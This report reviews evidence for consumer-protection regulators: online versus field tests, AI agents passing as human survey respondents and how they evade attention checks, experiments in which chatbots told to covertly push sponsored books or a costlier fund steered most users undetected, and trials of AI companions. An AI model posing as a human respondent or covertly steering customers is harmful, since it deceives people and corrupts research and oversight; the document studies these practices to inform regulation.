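People are usually more attentive in a test than in a real market. Focus group members are paid to study a graph, while a customer may never open the statement. UCLA Anderson Review describes the same problem with a video about COVID-19 vaccines. Texting people a link to the video did not increase vaccinations, a result that researchers had not expected from people's answers to hypothetical scenarios. American law has required card statements to show the payment that would clear the debt in three years, but Keys and Wang (2016), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, found that fewer than 1% of accounts adopted it. They estimated that the disclosures saved cardholders $62 million a year, compared with more than $2 billion if everyone anchored to the minimum had switched.

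In the survey, a cardholder could enter £300 and feel responsible without spending anything, but the same answer on the app would have emptied her bank account. Researchers can easily add real stakes when a study concerns a small purchase, as in the bookshop experiment, but no ethics reviewer would let them collect £300 from participants. Online tests of large or risky decisions will therefore nearly always be hypothetical.

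People in a test usually see a screen once, while customers may see it every month or every day. The new direct debit screen reduced the share paying only the minimum by 10.9 percentage points at the second statement and by about 7 points from the sixth onward. The effect shrank partly because customers with the normal screen gradually moved off the minimum on their own. Repetition can also strengthen an effect. An app that repeatedly asks for permission to send notifications may wear down people who refused the first time, in which case a single-session test would understate the harm.

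A test may measure an intermediate outcome and miss the one that matters, as happened with the direct debits. Online tests are especially prone to this because changes in debt, sleep and regret take longer to appear than a survey lasts.

Firms also respond to rules, and a test can rarely show how. The second British lender stopped its trial after a week, worried by the size of the effect on direct debits. Lenders earn interest on the debt that the remedy was meant to reduce, so they have little reason to make the remedy work. During a trial the firm shows customers the regulator's design, but under a rule it produces its own. A rule to hide the minimum would probably not stop a lender from suggesting another low amount, and the trial would not have measured the effect of that.

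### How often online and field results agree

One failed remedy could be an unlucky case, so a better guide is to test several nudges online and compare the results with known field results. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) did this for five recent field studies on different subjects, using four styles of imaginary scenario for each. The 20 preregistered experiments had 16,071 participants in total, according to an earlier abstract, *Prospects for using hypothetical nudges to approximate real behavior change*. The scenarios generally got the direction of the effect right, but their estimates of its size varied widely around the field results.

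Five nudges are a small sample, and the researchers could only use nudges that somebody had thought worth trying in the field. Part of the variation in effect size is ordinary noise. Each group had at least 200 people, and for an evenly split yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two groups of 200 has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Larger online samples would reduce that noise, but not the kind of error that affected the credit card survey, which had 3,044 participants and a margin of error of only 2.5 points either way.

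Evidence on food labels is less favorable. Chandon, a marketing researcher, compared a randomized trial sponsored by the French government with a laboratory study of simplified nutrition labels in which participants' choices had real consequences. He suggests that the gap between the two effect sizes "may actually be very large", at least for nudges toward healthy eating.

Whether an online test and a field trial agree on direction also depends on the outcome measured. In the credit card survey, hiding the minimum payment cut the share of people who paid exactly that amount by 95%. In the American app, it cut the share by about 28% after three statements, so the survey got the direction right but overstated the size more than threefold. The regulator was concerned with the amount people paid. The survey found a large increase in that amount, but the field trial found none.

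Online tests seem most dependable when the real decision is nearly the same as the one tested, where a person reads a screen, understands it or doesn't, and clicks. Defaults are an example. Hiding an option on the direct debit screen changed real customers' choices as much as online work could have led anyone to expect, but later steps cancelled the benefit. Automatic enrollment in pensions has a better record. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite Danish evidence that it raises people's savings even after allowing for other adjustments they make, although recent studies find smaller long-run effects than early ones.

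Earlier field trials are a better source of ideas than intuition or surveys alone. For a trial on COVID-19 boosters, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues collected nudges from field tests, online surveys and experts' predictions. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the nudges that had already worked in the field worked again.

### AI agents in survey panels

All these comparisons assume that the online participants are human. Regulators recruit participants from commercial panels, which pay members small sums to complete studies, and an AI agent can now complete those studies in a web browser instead. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave coherent and plausible answers and passed 99.8% of attention checks. He argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. *How online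 studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that the old protections fail because researchers designed them to catch careless or confused people, while language models follow complex instructions reliably.

Attention checks can now make a sample worse. Suppose 900 people and 100 AI agents take part, and the check removes 300 inattentive people but no agents. The agents' share rises from 10% to 14%.

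Random assignment does not solve the problem, because agents end up in every group and become part of the average:

measured effect = (1 − s) × effect on people + s × effect on agents

AI agents in an online test's sample can distort the measured effect of a remedy. Suppose a warning improves people's choices by 10 points and agents make up a fifth of the sample. If the agents ignore the warning, the measured effect is 8 points, a tolerable error that understates the remedy. But agents may respond much more strongly than people do, because they read all the text on the page, including the small print that customers skip. If the warning changes agents' choices by 60 points, the measured effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 points, twice the true effect. Tests of disclosure would be the most vulnerable, since their purpose is to find out whether people notice the information.

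The best measurement so far of AI agents answering online surveys is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. Several tests were useless because real people often failed them. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the verified humans and every commercial agent that had only simple instructions. The researchers then ran the tests on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

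| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| Verified humans, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard (MTurk) | 41.0% |

A failed test doesn't prove that the respondent was an AI agent, because a person who pastes in an answer she has looked up could also fail. Prolific's failure rate was not statistically different from that of the verified humans. The MTurk panel had the highest failure rate, and its respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the verified humans did. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test.

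The platforms argue that the alarm is excessive. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific's own staff, in which the company's checker caught all 125 surveys that AI tools had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Prolific has an interest in that result, and with a sample of this size the checker could still miss about 2% of such agents. But Zhang and colleagues, who don't work for the platforms, also found little sign of agents on Prolific, and they think it unlikely that many cleverer agents went undetected. One designer who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the researchers never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

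That protection depends on the cost of AI, so it weakens as AI gets cheaper. It also wouldn't deter a company with a commercial interest in the result of a regulator's experiment, because $6 a response would be a trivial expense for it. A regulator would make such interference easier by announcing which panel and tests it uses.

Partial use of AI is harder to detect than full automation. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, ran a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many answers looked machine-written. Rilla and colleagues also describe how participants who suspect AI is present behave differently even if it isn't. This complicates experiments on chatbots, because participants' beliefs about AI may be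 part of what the regulator wants to measure.

To detect or block AI agents posing as participants, researchers can record typing rhythm, hide instructions on the page that only a machine would read, block pasting, show instructions as images, or ask for spoken answers. Better agents can learn to imitate typing or ignore hidden text, and voice or video recording raises privacy concerns and may put off the people regulators most want to hear from. Supervised video calls are the safest option but also the most expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests, changing them often, and checking each one on people the researchers have met. Regulators can also use real customer records, as the FCA did for its credit card trials, because these measure the debt of actual customers. Some researchers propose using AI models in place of participants, which bears on whether experiments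 can keep up with AI products.

### What an online result can justify

The case for online tests rests on the fact that they are usually easier to pass than the real market. Participants are paying attention, and good intentions cost them nothing. A notice that people fail to understand under those conditions is unlikely to do better on a phone in a busy shop. Imagine 100 candidate remedies, of which 20 would work in the market, in line with Halpern's estimate that fewer than one in four ideas succeed. Suppose an online test passes 90% of the good remedies and 40% of the bad ones:

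| | Would work in the market | Would not work | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes online | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Fails online | 2 | 48 | 4% |

The test halves the number of field trials but wrongly rejects two good remedies. The pass rates are invented, but the pattern will hold for any test that is much better at passing good remedies than at stopping bad ones. An inexpensive test that rejects half the bad ideas can be very useful when a field trial needs tens of thousands of customers and a willing firm. Often the alternative to an online test is no test, as it was for the FCA when no lender would hide the minimum payment.

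A remedy that fails an online test may still work in real markets. Reminders work because people forget, and people forget little during a ten-minute survey, so an online test of overdraft alerts would probably miss their benefit. The same applies to protections against habits that take weeks to form.

The case against relying on online tests to estimate the size of an effect is just as strong. Guttman-Kenney lists about ten papers, from several countries, that found the same effect of hiding the minimum payment on a credit card. The FCA replicated the result twice with larger samples and compared the answers with real payments. Replication could not reveal the error because no study had participants spend their own money. Even an official who cut the online estimate by 90% would have predicted a rise of about one point, at the very top of the range consistent with the field data.

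A regulator with only a good online result can therefore say that a design is able to mislead people or, if the difference is large, that one notice is easier to understand than another. It can drop a remedy that people didn't notice or understand, provided the test had enough participants and the remedy doesn't need time to work. It can't use the measured effect as the expected benefit in an impact assessment or claim that consumers will be better off. If it has to act anyway, it has good reason to choose rules worth having even if the effect is close to zero, because they cost little or because fairness requires them, and to collect data from firms once the rules are in force.

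A regulator may also prefer a stronger remedy. Guttman-Kenney cites a study of Quebec, which raised the minimum payment to 5% of the balance. Credit card debt fell and stayed lower, although some people lost access to cards. The rule applied regardless of how people read a payment screen, and an online test of such screens would not have measured the harm to people who lost their cards.

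## Experiments on chatbots that sell

Researchers have tested chatbots that sell products, both online and on a live marketplace, and the chatbots changed what people bought in both settings. A regulator can't decide whether to object from this result alone, because a chatbot can raise sales either by misleading customers or by answering questions that nobody else would have answered. Most of the experiments could not distinguish between the two.

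### The bookshop experiment

Salvi and colleagues ran the bookshop experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Whenever a participant looked for books, the software secretly picked a random fifth of the results and promoted them as sponsored. Because the software picked them at random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

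Some participants used a search page that listed ten books per page, with sponsored books in the top two places. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five then-leading models and suggested five books at a time. One version of the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. A third had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on those titles. The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

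Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed nothing scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
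| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from the search page to the neutral chatbot made a difference of 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models did about equally well, so a regulator could not solve the problem by steering shops toward a particular supplier.

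The persuasive chatbot rarely lied outright. It praised sponsored books far more than the others, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the association may not be causal. Still, a rule against false claims would miss most of what the chatbot did, because it seems to have influenced people mainly by showing little enthusiasm for the other books.

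Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it had orders to hide its intent.

### What the label did

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure of this kind is necessary but far from sufficient. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, and the sample was planned to detect differences of about ten points. The unlabelled chatbot also ran in January and the labelled one in February, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. The experiment therefore can't show that labels have no effect, but it does show that people chose sponsored books about twice as often with a labelled persuasive chatbot as with a neutral one.

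To test whether people valued what they had chosen, the researchers let them swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

Another reading is that participants were easy to sway because most of them probably did not care much which book they got. Roughly two thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. The swap is also a coarse measure, since it shows whether a book is worth more than a dollar to someone but not whether she would have liked another one better. With about 400 people per group, it would usually fail to detect a difference of less than nine percentage points.

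The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five points in all three persuasive versions, including the labelled one, and by 1.2 points on the search page, which could be chance. Some people evidently resented the chatbot's methods once they understood them, though most who had kept their book still did. (In the end the researchers couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people their price instead, but participants made their choices expecting a book.)

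### A choice with a right answer

It is hard to say that someone chose the wrong book, because tastes differ. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering investors two virtual funds that tracked the same index, one of which was certain to leave them with less money. They ran the experiment online at the University of Bayreuth in April and May 2026, with 2,300 people playing investors and others playing advisers or a bank.

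Each investor first decided how many of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Only then did she see the fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and Fund B took 6 units and 3%. The index multiplies both funds by the same number, so for a payment of x units the comparison is:

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91  Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Fund A is better when x is below 66.7, and Fund B is better above that. Someone who pays in 100 units has 89.2 units invested with A and 91.2 with B, whatever the market does, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect which fund is better for her.

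A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then advised some of the investors. The researchers randomly assigned it to promote either the better or the worse fund for each investor. They presented it to some investors simply as an AI adviser, and told others that their bank had supplied it and that the bank, played by another participant, could earn a bonus from their choice. Human advisers on commission did the same job in other groups.

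| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot with no disclosed interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In both cases, it influenced investors more than lay advisers did. Its lead over professional advisers was smaller, and also less certain because only 200 investors met with a professional.

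Investors' ability to choose well on their own did little to protect them from bad advice. Among investors for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did after talking to a chatbot that promoted Fund A. Most investors sent the chatbot just one message.

Disclosing the bank's interest had no measurable effect, though an effect of several points in either direction remains possible. The disclosure was also vague, since investors learned that the bank could gain from their choice but not which choice would earn it money. It was more like a general notice about conflicts of interest than a label on a product.

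Customers stood to lose very little. Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence on average, and nobody lost more than about 9 pence on average, while a successful human adviser earned £2.50. The result is strong evidence that a chatbot can persuade people to choose a plainly worse product, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so with pensions, where customers might check the fees or ask a second adviser.

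### Two smaller experiments

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave each of 265 participants €15 to buy a clothing item on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive items.

People with a chatbot spent more than the search group, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average. Amazon ratings of the products they bought did not differ meaningfully. But with about 66 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in quality, and star ratings are a poor measure of quality.

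Spending also rose with the ordinary chatbots, which had no instructions to sell anything. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products the chatbots showed, because the chatbots favored established brands while Amazon's search favors best sellers. A ban on hidden sales instructions would not prevent this increase.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, January 2024) provided early evidence that chatbots could steer shoppers. In the experiment, 528 British participants talked for ten minutes with a GPT-4 assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. When the assistant favored *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of participants picked that book, compared with 34% when it favored *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants did not buy the book they picked.

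Participants had read in the instructions that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell certain books, yet 39% noticed no steering. Among those who noticed it, the assistant's preference still shifted choices by about 30 points. The label's weak effect in the later bookshop experiment was consistent with both findings.

The often-quoted figure of 36% compares two biased assistants with each other. Werner and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because they reasoned that its result would always fall between the other two. That is plausible, but without the neutral result we can't tell how far either assistant moved people from what they would have chosen anyway. If the neutral result were exactly halfway, each assistant would have shifted choices by 18 percentage points.

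### Customers spending their own money

The best field evidence comes from seven randomized experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analyze them in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. One of the researchers worked for the platform at the time, and two were its consultants.

The experiment closest to chatbot selling covered 44,614 customers who had asked a pre-purchase question about a product sold by the platform itself. About two thirds got a generative AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Customers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average. About 7.3% of them bought something, compared with about 6.0% of the others, while the average amount spent per buyer did not differ significantly.

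On the same platform, customers who talked to the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those who talked to a human agent, though the margin of error ran from about 6% less to 14% more. Most of the 16.3% gain therefore seems to come from having questions answered, whether by a chatbot or a person. The platform's other uses of AI had smaller effects. Interpreting search queries better raised sales by 2.9% and adding AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%, while rewriting advertisement titles had no significant effect.

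Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, announced the research with a quote from one of them saying that AI makes shopping "clearer, simpler, and more trustworthy" for consumers. The researchers are more careful in the paper, where they acknowledge that higher sales could reflect distorted choices. They could not separate the effects of information from those of persuasion, partly because the platform did not share the conversations.

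Comparisons without random assignment can give the opposite result. According to the University of Hamburg Business School's *ChatGPT redirects to e-commerce websites* (2025), visitors who reached online shops through ChatGPT and similar systems bought less than visitors from traditional channels such as affiliate links. But someone who clicks an affiliate link may already have decided to buy, so this difference is weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbot was.

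### Whether more sales mean harm or help

For every 1,000 customers who asked the marketplace a question, the chatbot produced about 13 additional buyers. Sales figures don't show whether the chatbot helped these customers learn that a charger fit their phone or talked them into buying one they didn't need.

Fang and colleagues checked for regret and found that, over the following year, buyers who had used the chatbot did not return significantly more or fewer of their orders and left slightly more good ratings. This is reassuring about serious dissatisfaction, but return rates can miss regret. If buyers normally return 5% of orders, and all 13 extra buyers regretted their purchase but only one in ten returned it, the return rate among the 73 buyers would rise to 5.9%. With about 3,100 buyers in the whole experiment, a rise that small would usually be hard to distinguish from chance.

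A product that is worse for everyone gives a clearer test, as the Bayreuth funds did. Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026), in *Agentic Marketing*, registered a trial in April that applies the same idea to featured badges, preselected options and obstructed information. It counts how often 200 people choose a lottery that is strictly worse than the alternative. Few real products are worse in every respect, though. For other products, researchers could ask people beforehand what they want and how much they would pay, as the European Commission's privacy experiment did, and then check whether the chatbot moved them away from those preferences.

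A marketplace can follow its customers, so it could also measure whether they paid more for an equivalent item, bought less elsewhere or later, and came back. Fang and colleagues could not observe repeat purchases or spending on other platforms. A regulator with the power to demand data could ask for both, and for the chatbot's instructions to see whether it was supposed to answer questions or push particular goods.

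### What the chatbot is compared with

The size of a chatbot's effect depends on what the other group gets, and for a regulator the right comparison is whatever customers would have if the rule were in force. The Bayreuth results allow several comparisons for the same behavior, a bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund:

| Comparison group | Fall in correct choices | Rule it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
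| The same chatbot promoting the better fund | 54.8 points | A duty to recommend the better product |
| No advice | 28.5 points | A ban on chatbot advice |
| Lay person on commission, also promoting the worse fund | 13.6 points | A rule that sends customers to an ordinary salesperson |
| Professional on commission, also promoting the worse fund | 3.2 points | A rule that sends customers to a professional adviser |

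The 54.8 points are probably a fair estimate of the difference an honest chatbot would make in this setting, because the model was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to identify the better fund without telling it to promote anything. Commissioned professionals steered people almost as effectively as the chatbot, which suggests that a rule replacing it with them would achieve little.

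A search page is the right comparison for a regulator considering a complete ban on shopping chatbots. A neutral chatbot is better for judging a rule about how shops instruct their chatbots, because customers would still be chatting. The two comparisons gave similar results in the bookshop experiment, 38.8 and 34.4 points. In the marketplace experiment, the chatbot did much better than no service and about as well as a person, so the result depends entirely on the comparison.

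The experiments differ in other ways that affect how far a regulator can rely on them:

| Experiment | Participants | Model | At stake | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 American e-book readers | Five leading models of early 2026 | A book worth up to $10, or one dollar | Choosing a sponsored book |
| Greubel and colleagues | 2,300 online investors | GPT-5 mini | A few pence | Choosing the better fund |
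| Zac and Gal | 265 people in a laboratory | ChatGPT and Gemini | Up to €15 | Spending and product ratings |
| Werner and colleagues | 528 British adults | GPT-4 | Nothing | Choosing between two novels |
| Fang and colleagues | 44,614 marketplace customers | The platform's chatbot of 2023 | Customers' own money | Spending, returns and ratings |

In the experiments with the largest effects, the stakes were low and the chatbots had explicit instructions to steer participants. Only the marketplace customers spent their own money, and Fang and colleagues report nothing to indicate that their chatbot favored particular products. So nobody has yet published a field experiment on the case that worries regulators most, in which a chatbot with a hidden sales target sells to customers spending their own money.

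### Which rules the findings support

The evidence supports a ban on all paid steering better than a ban on only undisclosed steering. A shop could comply with the narrower ban by adding a label, but in the bookshop experiment 55.5% of people who saw a label still chose a sponsored book. A rule against instructing a chatbot to favor paid products would target the cause that the experiment isolated.

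Because customers rarely notice when a chatbot steers them, an authority would have to see the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of these prompts. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording with moderate accuracy. This would help an inspector choose which conversations to read.

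A duty of loyalty would require the chatbot's operator to act in the customer's interest. Zac and Gal think such duties deserve serious consideration, and the Bayreuth experiment provides the best argument for one, since the same chatbot did a great deal of good or harm depending on whose interest it served. But 54.8 points is the most a duty could achieve there, because that figure assumes the chatbot would always promote the worse fund without the duty and always promote the better one with it. For most products, such as novels and T-shirts, nobody can prove which is better, so a court would need another way to recognize disloyalty.

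Greubel and colleagues suggest a narrower rule. A firm should not recommend a product that offers the same benefits as another and never leaves the customer better off, unless it records a reason specific to that customer. Financial law already goes some way in this direction, with obligations that bookshops don't have. EU firms that give investment advice must act in the client's best interests and may not reward staff for recommending one investment when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming a chatbot to favor a product. In the United States, brokers who advise retail customers can't meet their main conduct standard through disclosure alone.

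Labels have the least support as a protection, but they inform some people. The label and warning roughly doubled the detection score but left most of the sales effect in place. A regulator could reasonably require labels on the ground that people are entitled to know who pays, but should not assume in an impact assessment that labels will stop chatbots from steering people. Other designs may work better, and the tests of labels and reminders covered later are relevant to that question.

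### ChatGPT advertising and the Digital Fairness Act

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertising in the free version of ChatGPT. It promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, according to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its system will look more like the neutral bookshop chatbot, which barely changed what people chose, than the persuasive one. The 61.2% figure shows what could happen if advertisements and answers were no longer kept separate.

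Goutbeek doubts that such promises last, because Facebook's early assurances about user control eroded as its commercial incentives grew. This is a reason to put the separation into law, as Salvi and colleagues also suggest, and doing so would place little extra burden on OpenAI if it means to keep its word. The bookshop experiment may understate the risk, because its sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas an advertiser on a chatbot that knows a user's worries and habits could choose whom to persuade.

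Article 10 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative interfaces, and it could cover a chatbot that steers customers. A hidden sales instruction would probably count as part of how a trader operates an interface, though a court would have to decide that. The experiments would be useful evidence that the instruction distorts choices. Article 11, on influencers, fits less well. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" on every paid communication, but it defines influencers by their popularity with an audience, and a shop's chatbot has no audience in that sense. Extending it to chatbots would also mean relying on the kind of disclosure that did little in the bookshop experiment.

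AI agents, which can make a purchase on the user's behalf, are a harder case. Before the Commission published its proposal, the legal scholar Christoph Busch warned that the reform risked overlooking them without tailored safeguards (MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025)). On the day of publication, Sibony and colleagues still listed AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's level of protection needed careful study.

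The experiments with human shoppers can't settle that question, because a person always made the final choice. A shopper who tells an agent to buy a black T-shirt for under €15 may never see the page where a label would appear. A duty of loyalty would still apply to the agent, and a researcher could test whether the agent met it by comparing its purchase with what the shopper would have picked from the same shop, given time to look.

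## Experiments on AI companions

Harm from an AI companion may build up over hundreds of conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 would stop children under 15 from opening social media accounts by themselves and would regulate the chatbots they talk to.

Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The duty covers general chatbots as well as dedicated companions. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and, except for small firms, monitor them afterwards. Children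 under 13 could use these chatbots only through parental tools, according to *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026).

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports Commissioner Virkkunen's statement that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. That restriction goes much further than Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, which mainly gives adults an off switch.

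### What an experiment would have to show

To match the wording of Article 14, an experiment would compare a companion that has a relationship-like feature with the same companion without it. It would measure dependence, run long enough for it to form, and involve minors, or at least people who respond as minors do. No trial described here does all of this.

The word "likely" is also hard to interpret. Suppose a trial found that 4% of teenagers became dependent on a companion that told them it missed them, compared with 2% of those whose companion did not. The feature would have doubled the risk, but 96% of the teenagers who had it would not be dependent. It would pass if "likely" refers to what happens to a typical child, but might fail if the word covers harm to a foreseeable minority. The experiment can provide the percentages, but the legislator or the court has to choose between those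 readings.

Trials also need a definition of dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users' own accounts, people came to depend on a chatbot after telling it their problems and receiving support. Some were distressed when it later responded unexpectedly, and one wrote to the chatbot that she was "completely heartbroken". A trial questionnaire could therefore ask whether people turn to the chatbot before anyone else and how they feel when it changes or is unavailable. Attachment alone is a poor measure, because a lonely teenager may find comfort in a companion without being harmed.

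### Giving people a chatbot

The largest trial that measured dependence came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to free conversation, a daily personal question or a daily impersonal one. That made nine groups of about 109 people.

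Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of the chatbot but can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

The results differed from what the KIDS Act would lead one to expect. People with the expressive voice ended up slightly less dependent than those with text, by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with the neutral voice by 0.07. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but slightly less dependent, so whether a regulator worried about personal conversations or preferred them would have depended on which of the two outcomes it measured.

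These comparisons have two weaknesses. Fang, Liu and colleagues adjusted them for how long each person used the chatbot, but the chatbot's version affected how long people used it. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If a voice makes people less dependent per minute but keeps them talking longer, the adjustment removes part of the effect that a regulator cares about. The researchers also took their starting measure of dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that had already formed counts as part of the baseline.

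Other trials used companions, or chatbots built to resemble them. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

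The chatbot did no better than the journal, but the trial was small. With about 99 students per group, it could reliably detect differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.3 after adjusting for how lonely each student was at the start. It would probably have missed a modest benefit or harm from the chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either talk to Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Few people would call a word game habit emotional dependence, so a daily habit of using a companion app is not proof of emotional dependence either.

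De Freitas and colleagues concluded that using an AI companion makes people feel less lonely (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). People who sent the chatbot more messages reported a larger fall in loneliness, but they chose how many to send, so the extra messages may not have caused the difference. In one experiment, 23% of the 406 people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 14% of the 421 in the control group. The researchers checked their result by matching people with similar demographics across the two groups. This helps if, for example, young men were quicker to leave, but it can't correct for people leaving because the chatbot annoyed them or didn't help them.

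### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of taking AI away rather than introducing it. They recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half agreed to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

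Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. People in this group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their working hours, general mood and broader well-being did not detectably change. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

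The trial can't establish that the benefit kept growing, although the second figure is larger than the first. The 95% intervals, about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first result and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, overlap substantially. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, and the first result only just reached statistical significance. As in the small nudge trials, an estimate like that is more likely to be too large than too small.

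Dropout was also uneven. It was 26% in the one-day group, which was offered $5.71 to abstain, and 14% in the two-week group, which was offered $80. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make that group look lonelier than it was. By a rough calculation, about 13.5% of the one-day participants who would have stayed for the larger payment are missing. For their absence to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have fallen by an average of 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's (0.10 / 0.135). That is a large difference for two weeks, so dropout probably explains at most part of the result.

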